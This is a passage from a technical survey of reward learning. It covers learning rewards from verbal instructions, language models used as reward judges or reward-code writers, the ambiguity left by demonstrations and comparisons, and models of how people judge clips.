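The first term favours words that lead the listener to the best option currently available. The second favours words that describe the reward, whatever the options are. α is the weight the speaker gives to the present choice relative to later ones. At α = 1, all the information about the reward comes from the action that the words pick out, as in methods that first translate a sentence into an action and then apply IRL.

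To test this, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One player received a hidden list of eight weights for features such as airline, price and number of stops, and had to describe the best of three flights to the other. In later rounds with new flights, the second player could either guess or ask for another description. The pair earned more for a correct guess made without asking, which gave the first player a reason to say things that would also help in later rounds. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances in 813 games.

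They then gave the utterances to their model, which used BERT, a pretrained language network, to connect words with flights and with weights. After each utterance, they measured how often the inferred weights picked the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three. The combined model, with α = 0.5, was right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for a model using only the action term and 57.8 percent for one using only the reward term. Guessing would give 33 percent, and knowing three of the eight weights perfectly but nothing about the others would give 60.2 percent.

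The description of the reward therefore contributed more than the choice of flight, and adding the choice improved the result by only 1.3 points. The choice contributed relatively more as the conversation went on. People kept mentioning the same few features, usually the ones with the most extreme weights, so later utterances repeated much of the earlier ones, but each new choice of flight still provided some evidence about all eight features. With five or more utterances, the combined model did significantly better than the reward-only model.

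These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, and the players were describing weights they had been given instead of their own tastes. Even in these games, the part of the model that matches words to flights picked the right flight only 74 percent of the time. When the researchers skipped the rounds in which it was wrong, the combined model's lead over the reward-only model after six utterances grew to 6 points, so some of the remaining error came from matching words to flights rather than from the theory of why people speak.

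Sumers and colleagues asked when a helpful speaker should give an instruction and when a description is better. In their setting, a guide helps a tourist to pick mushrooms whose value depends on their colour and pattern. An instruction names one mushroom, such as the spotted red one. A description gives the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue. If the tourist will make $H$ choices, the usefulness of an utterance is

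$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{now}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big) U_{\text{future}},$$

where $U_{\text{now}}$ is the reward the tourist can expect from the mushrooms in front of them and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average reward over patches they haven't seen yet. When $H$ is 1, the guide cares only about the current patch and an instruction is best. As $H$ grows, descriptions do better because they still apply when the named mushroom isn't there. In one simulation with a long horizon, the guide described the value of green, which was irrelevant to the first patch but mattered most for later ones.

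People behaved in much the same way. Sumers and colleagues analysed 2,772 choices from 99 online participants, each of whom advised 28 tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. Of the 99 participants, 96 used both.

A learner can use the type of utterance to infer the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker was thinking. An instruction probably means the speaker was thinking about the present, so the learner should generalise from it more cautiously than from a description. A pragmatic listener that inferred both the horizon and the reward earned an average of 0.94 per choice in new patches. This was slightly better than the 0.93 earned by a listener that knew the true horizon, because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. Listeners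 that assumed a fixed horizon did worse.

Verbal advice also helped agents that then learned by trial and error. Over 25 choices, regret was 12.14 for an agent without advice and 9.42 for one with advice and a known horizon.

In theory, a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are really worth +1. Participants regularly chose the true statement even when the exaggeration would have earned more. This truthfulness makes it easier to infer the speaker's reward function. In the desk example, a truthful speaker with the intended weights would not say "stay close to the person", and one with the rival weights would not say "keep away from the person". "Keep away from the laptop" then raises the probability of the intended weights to 67 percent instead of 65, and either sentence about the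 person shows which weights the speaker has.

The mushroom experiment avoided the problem of grounding because participants chose their words from menus and the listener was given the meaning of every option. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) used free-form comments from live interactions. One of its methods measures whether a comment is positive or negative about each feature, and another trains a network to predict rewards directly from words and context. A pragmatic version of the feature-based method came close to human performance. The network outperformed a literal version of that method on the recorded comments, but the two tied when each learned from individual people. Tests on recorded comments can therefore overestimate a listener's ability.

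### A reward function for each command

A robot that will receive many commands can learn what each one means from demonstrations of people or programs carrying it out. MacGlashan and colleagues used such demonstrations to connect English commands with reward functions. Their earlier paper, *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014), showed that a system could learn the meanings of individual words this way, and tested the system on commands from a user study.

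*Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017) describes the later system, which builds a reward function from true-or-false tests, such as whether an object is in a certain room. These tests act as a small artificial language, and the system translates English into it with IBM Model 2, a statistical machine translation method. The translation is a template with gaps for objects, which the system fills from the robot's surroundings, so "take the mug to the kitchen" and "take the book to the kitchen" can share a template. However, someone has to write the tests in advance, and the system can't translate a command about anything they don't cover.

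In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-written tests with a neural network that takes images as input. They reasoned that "go to the fruit bowl" requires different movements in every house, but the reward can be the same everywhere because it only has to detect a fruit bowl. The network separately processes the command, word by word, and the robot's four views of the room, then multiplies the two results and outputs a reward.

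Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a house, a command and demonstrations of that command.
2. Using a map of the house, compute the best policy for the current reward and how often it would take each action in each state.
3. Raise the reward where the demonstrations went more often than this policy, and lower it where they went less often.

This is maximum-entropy IRL with a sentence added as an input. The change to the network's parameters θ is

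$$\sum_{s,a} \big(\rho^{D}(s,a) - \rho^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s), a, \ell),$$

where $\rho^D$ counts how often the demonstrations took action $a$ in state $s$, $\rho^*_\theta$ does the same for the policy, $o(s)$ is what the robot sees and $\ell$ is the command. One network serves all the commands. Training needs a map, but the finished reward needs only images and words.

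Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated houses. In some tasks, the robot had to go to a place or object, and in others it had to move an object from one place to another. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the best actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Using a discriminator as the reward | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
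| Language-conditioned reward | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Network trained on the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In new houses, where copied movements no longer fitted the layout, the robot succeeded about four times as often with the learned reward as with copied actions. The discriminator did just as well in training but transferred less well. A common mistake was to reward the robot for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

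These results came from a planner that knew the layout of each house. When an agent had to learn by trial and error from the same reward, success in new houses fell from 36.4 to 8.0 percent. Extra rewards for getting closer to the goal raised it to 14.9 percent, but computing them required the map. Without the extra rewards, the network trained on the true reward also fell, to 9.2 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from exploration, since a wandering agent hardly ever reached the goal. With the extra rewards, however, that network recovered to 57.5 percent. Fu and colleagues suggest that the reward learned from demonstrations had small random variations, which misled an agent that hadn't yet found the large reward at the goal.

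This network starts without any knowledge of words and learns language almost entirely from its training examples. All its commands follow fixed patterns such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". The reward is therefore easy to trace to its source, but the network can't interpret "be careful with the coffee" unless someone has demonstrated commands of that kind. Robometer builds on a pretrained model, so it can use a much wider vocabulary, but it also introduces assumptions that the person giving the instruction never stated.

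### Language models as judges

Large language models learn from human writing what words like "stubborn" or "fair" usually mean. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this knowledge by having GPT-3 give the rewards. Before training, the user describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples. After each attempt by the agent, a program sends GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's text and a description of what happened, and asks whether this was what the user wanted. The program converts a yes to a reward of 1 and a no to 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on these rewards.

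The method was tested on three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer, according to preferences such as rejecting anything under 30 percent. In four simple two-player games, the agent had to find outcomes that met a well-known standard, such as equality. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, it had to bargain in a given style, such as competitive or stubborn.

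| Task | Correct rewards, baseline | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The baseline for the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation is a small model trained on the same examples. That model couldn't process the short explanations that came with some examples, so GPT-3 had more information. For the two-player games, the baseline is GPT-3 prompted without any mention of what the user wanted.

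That second baseline, which states no objective, helps separate the person's meaning from the model's prior assumptions. Its rewards still produced agents that were right 54 percent of the time, partly by luck, because each game has only four outcomes and several may be correct. Naming the objective raised the figure to 88 percent.

The rewards became less accurate for most objectives when the researchers shuffled which payoffs belonged to which moves. They suspect this was because GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of these games in training. GPT-3 correctly defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality. Rawlsian fairness favours the outcome that is best for the worst-off player, but GPT-3's definition was only partly correct, so a user who asks for Rawlsian fairness gets rewards based on that definition.

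In the Ultimatum Game, a single example was enough when it came with a short explanation. Removing the explanation lowered reward accuracy by about 32 percent on average. This is good evidence that GPT-3 was using what the user wrote, since its general knowledge was the same in both cases. In the negotiation task, too, the quality of the explanations affected accuracy more than the choice of examples or the exact name of the style.

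Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study with ten people, who chose a negotiating style or invented their own, then labelled three example negotiations yes or no and gave reasons. They trained one agent on these labels and another on the same examples with the labels reversed. Participants rated how well each agent matched their chosen style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56. The labels therefore changed the behaviour in the right direction. But an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, and the test can't show whether GPT-3 captured what was distinctive about one person's idea of "polite".

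A yes-or-no reward also discards differences between paths that get the same answer. If the request is "keep away from the laptop", the judge would give 1 to paths B and C and 0 to A and D. The arm would have no reason to prefer B to C, although the person values B 2 points higher. Kwon and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities for its possible answers as a finer scale. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow language, notes that calling a model for rewards during training is slow and that the robot's situations may be unlike those the model learned from.

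### Language models that write reward code

If a language model writes the reward function as a program, it doesn't have to be called each time a reward is computed. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) used a language model to expand a short request into a fuller description of the motion, then to turn that description into reward code. A motion planner used the code to work out the robot's movements. Text2Reward, from the same year, gave the model a description of the environment in code and had it write a dense reward, which scores progress during the task. People could then watch the trained robot and describe the changes they wanted.

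Eureka, also from 2023, added a search. A language model reads the source code of a simulator and writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one, scores the policies with a separate measure of success, and gives the results back to the model, which writes improved candidates. The search can find a reward function that trains a good policy even when the first candidates don't. But people write the measure of success used to select candidates, and if it is wrong, the search increasingly favours reward functions that produce the wrong behaviour.

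Later systems have mainly changed how the search works. R* (2025) evolves the reward's structure and adjusts its numerical parameters separately. RF-Agent searches through a tree of possible reward functions, and *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) uses a two-level framework. REvolve uses human feedback to evolve the reward, which is useful when nobody can write a good measure of success. *ROOT* (2026) looks for rewards that produce the behaviour a user has specified. Even a search that finds higher-scoring rewards can't recover a preference that appears in neither the user's instructions nor the measure of success.

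The desk example shows how much a language model may have to add to an instruction. Suppose someone says "keep away from the laptop", and the model writes a reward with a penalty of 5 per step above the laptop and 1 per step of length. Path B scores −6 and C scores −9, so the arm takes B, as the person wants. If the model also assumes that nobody wants hot coffee near them and adds a penalty of 3 per step near the person, B scores −12 and C still scores −9. The arm then takes C, and the person loses 2 points.

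Both programs are consistent with the sentence. All their numbers, and every difference between them, come from the model's assumptions. The assumption about hot coffee is true of this person and would have ruled out the rival weights before the person said anything. The model only got its size wrong. Assumptions like this are most useful where the person has said nothing, but there the person's words can't correct them.

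One way to measure the person's contribution to the reward is to change only the instruction, as Kwon and colleagues did with their reversed labels. If "keep away from the laptop" and "move the mug quickly" produced nearly the same reward, most of that reward would have come from the model.

### What a sentence leaves out

Verbal instructions are good for specifying which features matter. Someone who says "keep away from the laptop" singles out one property among all those the robot can measure, which a demonstration of path B doesn't do. The instruction also applies to any desk with a laptop on it. Sumers and colleagues note that a speaker can warn about rare dangers the learner has never encountered, such as a poisonous mushroom.

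People often leave out what seems obvious to them. One of Fu and colleagues' houses had two beds, so "move the cup to the bed" could mean either one, and the robot couldn't ask which. At the desk, "keep away" without an object could stand for B and C, or for A and C. A demonstration given with the instruction can often supply the missing object.

An instruction can also leave out the conditions under which it applies. The person probably wants the arm to avoid the laptop only while the mug is full. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on the laptop or the person once the mug is empty. Path A then has a return of −4 and path B a return of −6, so an arm that still follows the rule on its way back takes an unnecessary detour.

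Above all, verbal instructions rarely specify how much one feature matters relative to another. Lin and colleagues found that even when people tried to describe their whole reward function, the trade-offs between features remained ambiguous. Suppose the learner knows all the intended weights except the laptop penalty, which is equally likely to be 2 or 4 points per step. With the same four sentences and β = 1, someone with a penalty of 2 says "keep away from the laptop" 63 percent of the time, and someone with a penalty of 4 says it 98 percent of the time. Hearing it raises the probability of the larger penalty from 50 to 61 percent.

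In another room, the arm can either pass over the laptop for three steps or take a detour that is nine steps longer. With the true penalty of 2 per step, crossing loses 6 points and the detour loses 9. But the learner's average estimate of the penalty is now 3.2, which puts the loss from crossing at 9.6, so it takes the detour and the person ends up 3 points worse off. Repeating the instruction would make the learner more confident in the larger penalty. If the learner instead showed the person both routes and they chose the crossing, the probability of the true penalty would rise from 39 to 93 percent.

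## How far each kind of data narrows the possible rewards

A single choice between two routes can teach the learner more about the laptop penalty than any number of repeated instructions. To separate the effect of the kind of data from the effects of human error and too few answers, we can imagine a person who always picks the option with the highest return, and a learner that knows what the options were.

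### The region that remains

Each choice then gives the learner an inequality, such as $-3w_L - 2w_P + 4w_S \ge 0$ for C over D. The three weights at the desk are a point in space, with one axis for each weight, and the inequality keeps only the points on one side of a plane. The part it keeps is a half-space. The feasible rewards are the points that lie in every half-space so far:

$$\mathcal{W}(D) = \{\, w : w^\top \Delta\Phi \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } \Delta\Phi \text{ from } D \,\}.$$

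Here $D$ is the data, and each $\Delta\Phi$ is the feature totals of a preferred trajectory minus those of the rejected one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces the idea of a feasible set to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, where it is only implicit.

All these planes pass through the origin, so any positive multiple of a feasible set of weights is also feasible, and the region is an endless cone. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, allow only weight vectors of length 1 or less, and use the volume of the remaining region as a measure of ambiguity. At the desk, those vectors fill a ball, and the data leave these shares of it:

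| Data received | Share of the ball left | Are the rival weights still feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Yes |
| A preference for C over D | 50% | No |
| A demonstration of B | 17% | Yes |
| The full ranking B, C, A, D | 2% | No |

The full ranking takes only three answers (B over C, C over A and A over D), because the others follow from them. The demonstration leaves a much smaller region of possible rewards than the single comparison does, but that region still contains the rival weights, so a small volume doesn't guarantee that a particular bad reward has been ruled out.

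### Few inputs and unlimited inputs

Larian and colleagues measured these volumes in a small gridworld with two features, where the region of possible rewards is a wedge of a disc. With five random inputs of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops (presses of an emergency switch). A comparison, correction or stop gives one inequality, while a demonstration gives one for every action the expert passed over.

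With unlimited inputs, comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations show only which trajectories are best from each starting point, while comparisons can also rank all the inferior ones. The paper's first proposition makes this precise, in three steps:

1. A demonstration requires an optimal trajectory to be at least as good as every other trajectory from the same start. Comparisons of the same pairs would give the same inequalities, so any reward that survives all the comparisons also survives all the demonstrations.
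2. Demonstrations never directly rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best. Some reward can therefore fit every demonstration and still rank those two wrongly.
3. Comparing the two eliminates that reward and others close to it, so the region shrinks.

In the desk example, C and D are such a pair, and the rival weights are such a reward. The second step fails if the demonstrations together imply the order of the inferior trajectories. The paper's appendix rules this out by assumption.

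Two further propositions make the same claim about corrections and stops. A correction compares trajectories with the same start, so unlimited corrections can narrow the possible rewards less than comparisons do only if the robot has more than one starting point. At the desk, where all four paths share a start, corrections and comparisons would produce the same ranking. The order among corrections, demonstrations and stops comes from a single gridworld, not from the propositions.

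It is also unclear how many comparisons a learner needs to narrow the possible rewards more than demonstrations do. Larian and colleagues tried from 1 to 20 inputs, with 100 random samples at each number. One demonstration already left only a narrow wedge of possible rewards, and later ones barely reduced it. The region left by comparisons kept shrinking and was almost as small at 15 to 20 inputs, but demonstrations still left the smallest volume at every number of inputs.

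Stops did worst because each one compares a trajectory with a version of itself that halts partway. Path A and its halted versions never go near the person, so the arm learns nothing about the weight for closeness to the person, however often the person stops it on that path.

In one of the paper's experiments, stops nevertheless led to less regret than comparisons. The researchers generated 50 grids containing lava, with a weight of −8 for standing in it and smaller penalties for standing next to it, for distance from the goal and for each step. They learned a reward from randomly drawn inputs and tested it on ten held-out grids. Most stops came just before the agent entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in their contact with it. An input that gives only one inequality can be very useful if that inequality concerns the feature that matters most.

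The advantage disappeared when a program that knew the true reward chose the inputs. In one set of results covering all 50 grids, average regret was then zero for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and 0.188 for stops.

### Rewards that no answers can separate

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however much data of one kind the learner collects. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much remains for many data sources. They treat a source as a function that turns a reward into data, such as a ranking of all trajectories. If two rewards produce the same data, no learner can tell from that data which one the person has.

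The simplest example is positive scaling, which changes no error-free choice.

Potential shaping, the safe kind of shaping that the boat race's targets lacked, is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ to each state, with 0 for the final state, and changes the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In one example, the arm can be in three states: start, halfway and delivered. It can go from start to delivered either directly or through halfway. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 2 at start, 20 at halfway and 0 at delivered.

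| Step | Original reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 | 15 |
| Halfway to delivered | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 | −10 |
| Start to delivered | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 | 3 |

The longer route is 3 points better than the direct one under both rewards, even though the original gives 10 points for its last step and the shaped reward takes 10 away. Under the original reward, the longer route has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the direct route has 5. Under the shaped reward, the longer route has 15 − 0.9 × 10 = 6 and the direct route has 3. Both returns fall by 2, the value of Φ at the start, because after discounting, the arm loses on leaving the halfway state what it gained from Φ on entering it. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete trajectories from this start can therefore separate the two rewards.

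Comparisons of shorter clips can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. If a person compares a clip of the longer route's first step with a clip of its second, the original reward favours the second and the shaped reward favours the first. Comparing clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, has this advantage only if people judge a clip solely by the rewards within it. Someone who judges how good the arm's decisions were would answer the same way under both rewards, since shaping doesn't change which decisions are good.

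A linear reward with a few hand-picked features rules out most shaping, because the shaped reward is rarely a weighted sum of the same features. A neural network reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of those features, so it doesn't rule out shaping in this way.

Optimal demonstrations narrow the possible rewards even less. An expert who always takes the best route never uses the direct step, so the learner would see the same behaviour whether that step's reward was 5, 7.9 or −1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal demonstrations cannot rule out any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits.

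Demonstrations also reveal only the average reward of an action whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose a fast turn spills the coffee half the time. Rewards of −10 for a spill and +4 for a clean turn average −3, and so do rewards of −3 for both outcomes. The expert decides before knowing the outcome, so they behave the same way under both sets of rewards. Comparing a recording with a spill to one without would reveal the difference.

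### What a person's errors can reveal

Error-free comparisons give the learner the order of the paths, but not how much their returns differ. Someone with a laptop weight of −4 instead of −2 also ranks the paths B, C, A, D, although the returns become −7, −9, −16 and −18.

The sizes of the weights matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the arm can either try to take path B, with a 30 percent chance of ending up on D, or take C for certain. Trying for B has an expected return of −8.5 under the intended weights and −10.3 under the larger laptop penalty, while C has a return of −9 under both. A person with the intended weights would want the arm to try for B, and a person with the larger laptop penalty would want it to take C.

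Now suppose the person makes mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts, and the learner knows that β is 1. The person would choose C over A 73 percent of the time under the intended weights, and 99.9 percent of the time under the larger laptop penalty. If the learner repeats the question often enough to measure this frequency, it can calculate the difference in return between C and A.

At the desk, three such frequencies are enough to find all the weights. The intended weights give 88 percent for B over C, 73 percent for C over A and 88 percent for A over D, which correspond to differences of 2, 1 and 2 points:

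$$2w_P - 3w_S = 2, \qquad -3w_L + 5w_S = 1, \qquad -2w_P - w_S = 2.$$

The intended weights, −2, −0.5 and −1, are the only solution. An error-free ranking of the same four paths left 2 percent of the ball of possible weights.

Skalse and colleagues show more generally that comparisons of segments leave less ambiguity about the reward with this kind of noise than without it. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, and real people are unlikely to match the formula exactly. A person who never errs could provide similar information by choosing between gambles, as in the choice between C and the attempt at B. That person's preferences over all such gambles determine the returns of complete trajectories up to a positive scale and a constant.

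A demonstrator who errs in a known way also reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, but the data still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how many values remain undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions add up to 1, so the expert's policy supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 values undetermined, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data of this kind cannot remove this ambiguity, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces.

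### Why one environment is not enough

Even a complete, error-free ranking of the four paths at one desk can fail to rule out a harmful reward. The weights −2, +0.3 and −1 slightly reward closeness to the person, yet they rank them in the intended order. In the next room, the same weights give path E a return of −4 and path F a return of −3.8, so the arm takes F, as it would under the rival weights.

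Further error-free answers about the same four paths can't narrow the region, because the learner already knows their order. But adding a demonstration of E, a path next door, to the demonstration of B reduces the region from 17 to 4 percent of the ball. A second demonstration of B doesn't reduce it at all.

Larian and colleagues prove a result about the feature differences between pairs of trajectories. If one environment allows a difference that no combination of the differences in another can produce, some reward fits all possible data from the other environment but contradicts a choice in this one. The desk without a laptop, for example, leaves the laptop weight untested, so every value of that weight fits the person's behaviour.

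The proof uses a direction in the space of weights that is at right angles to every feature difference in the first environment. Moving the true weights in that direction changes no choice in the first environment, but moving them far enough reverses a choice in the second. In the desk example, this means changing the laptop weight. Raising it from −2 to −1.5 changes no choice on the desk without a laptop, but on the original desk it puts path A (−8.5) ahead of path C (−9).

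Larian and colleagues also compare two gridworlds with the same true reward but different layouts. Every reward that fits the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but not the other way round. A reward learned from the first grid therefore works in both, while one learned only from the second may fail in the first. This example uses only demonstrations, so it doesn't illustrate the theorem's stronger claim about every kind of input. They also sampled 200 six-cell layouts and found that some left only a thin wedge of feasible rewards, while others left a much larger region.

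Demonstrations from a second environment can remove even the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the expert's errors follow the assumed formula. In the three-state chain, an impatient expert with a discount factor of 0.5 and the original reward goes straight to delivery, which earns a return of 5 instead of 4. With the shaped rewards in the table, the same expert would go through the halfway state, which earns 10 instead of 3. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two or three experts who share a reward but act in different environments.

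A reward function learned in only one environment can give an action the wrong average value when that environment changes slightly. Suppose one reward function gives a fast turn +4 without a spill and −10 with one, while another gives it −3 either way. When the chance of a spill is 50 percent, both average −3. If a lid reduces that chance to 10 percent, they average +2.6 and −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from demonstrations can give any average value to an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. This applies only if the reward may depend on the outcome as well as on the state and the action.

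Environments differ so much in what they reveal that a teacher should choose them carefully. Larian and colleagues wrote a program that first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then picks inputs within them. When it used demonstrations to teach rewards in ordinary gridworlds, it chose 4.3 environments on average, and the learned reward caused no regret in new environments. The same number of demonstrations spread at random covered 5.2 environments, and the learned reward caused regret. The program is given the true reward, so this shows what an ideal teacher could achieve. A learner choosing its own questions would have a harder task.

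### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

If the arm will work only where people taught it, much of this ambiguity doesn't matter. In the three-state chain, the arm goes through the halfway state under both the original and the shaped reward. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity unproblematic when all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. In a fixed environment, most of the data sources they study, including optimal demonstrations and comparisons with Boltzmann noise, are enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, as in the choice between C and the attempt at B.

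These results assume that training finds the best policy. If it doesn't, the ranking of the other policies matters too. For example, if training fails to find path B and finds the second-best path instead, the arm would take C under the intended weights but D, the path the person likes least, under the rival weights.

### Tasks that no reward function expresses

All of this assumes that the person has an intended reward for the learner to find. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward, the standard kind, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The paper proves this for tasks defined as sets of acceptable policies, orderings of policies and orderings of trajectories.

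A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express some instructions, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. A case with two decisions shows why. Suppose the person wants the arm to pass the laptop on the same side on the way out and on the way back, but doesn't mind which side, and the state on the way back doesn't record which side the arm took on the way out. Left both times and right both times should be equally good, and better than switching sides. If the reward favoured left on the way out, going out on the left and back on the right would beat right both times. The reward therefore can't favour either side on the way out, and the same reasoning applies to the way back, so switching sides earns as much reward as the two acceptable policies.

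The problem disappears if the state also records which side the arm took on the way out, but the designer has to realise that the task requires this.

Such tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments, and in nearly all the settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

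Adding environments can reduce ambiguity about the reward, but it can also make the task impossible to express with a single reward. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. In that case, even perfect data from every environment would not lead the learner to a single reward that expresses the task.

### Where verbal instructions fit

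These theorems don't cover verbal instructions. Skalse and colleagues analyse demonstrations and evaluations of trajectories, and Larian and colleagues add corrections and stops. Abel and colleagues only remark that a reward may fail to convey a task described in natural language, because rewards and language work at different levels of abstraction. For example, no reward based only on the arm's current position and movement can express the simple instruction "use the same side both ways".

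The half-space calculation also applies to instructions under Jeon and colleagues' model, in which a sentence stands for the average of the paths that fit it. Suppose a person who never errs says "keep away from the laptop" when they could have said any of the four sentences used earlier. Their choice gives three inequalities, which leave 35 percent of the ball. A comparison leaves 50 percent, and a demonstration of B leaves 17 percent. Unlike that demonstration, the instruction rules out the rival weights.

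The 35 percent applies only to that list of four sentences. A general theorem would require specifying everything people might say and how the learner grounds it, which is much harder than listing pairs of trajectories.

Hwang and colleagues use instructions differently, to infer which parts of the state are irrelevant. Their approach is a training method, not a theorem, but it has a simple geometric counterpart. Declaring a feature irrelevant sets its weight to zero, which reduces the region of possible weights in the desk example to a flat slice with no volume. No single comparison can do that, but a wrong inference can rule out the intended weights. This would happen if the learner took "keep away from the laptop" to mean that distance from the person doesn't matter, because the intended weights include −0.5 for each step near the person.

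## When people do not choose as the model assumes

To work out which rewards remain feasible, a learner has to assume a rule for how a person's wishes produce their answers, and people don't always follow that rule. They may judge a clip by what they expect to happen after it ends, or see only part of what the robot did. They may also misjudge the odds, or choose from fewer options than the learner assumes. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the resulting errors, and it can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

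### What people judge when they compare two clips

Suppose the desk is clear and the arm is four steps from where it should put the mug. One clip shows the arm moving two steps towards that place, and another shows it moving two steps away. Christiano and colleagues' formula scores a clip by summing its rewards, a total that later papers call the partial return. With a reward of −1 per step, both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people choose each one half the time, although most people would surely prefer the first.

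Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. If actions have predictable outcomes, the regret of a segment σ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. At the start, the best available return is −4. The first clip uses two steps and leaves two to go, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second uses two steps and leaves six to go, so its regret is 4. With negative regret in place of partial return, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that people choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

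If outcomes are uncertain, the regret of each step is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, which depends on the decision and not on luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it also has regret because buying the ticket was a poor decision. The two models predict the same preferences between complete trajectories that start in the same state and have predictable outcomes, such as paths A to D. Their predictions can differ for shorter clips.

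Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. The workers first learned these values as amounts of money, so the researchers knew the reward function and could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

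| Model of the person | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean probability. Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, so they were considering more than the rewards inside the clip.

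The researchers then learned reward functions from these answers. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that part, the model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

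Partial return describes people poorly, but a learner that assumes it can still work because the error is sometimes harmless. Suppose people judge the two desk clips by regret, and the learner assumes partial return. The learner can explain their answers by giving each step towards the goal a reward of 0 and each step away a reward of −2. These rewards equal the intended reward plus the change in $V^*$ at each step. Adding that change is potential shaping, so the best path stays the same. But the learned reward has the position of the goal built into it. If the person wants the mug on the other side of the desk tomorrow, the same reward will send the arm to the old place.

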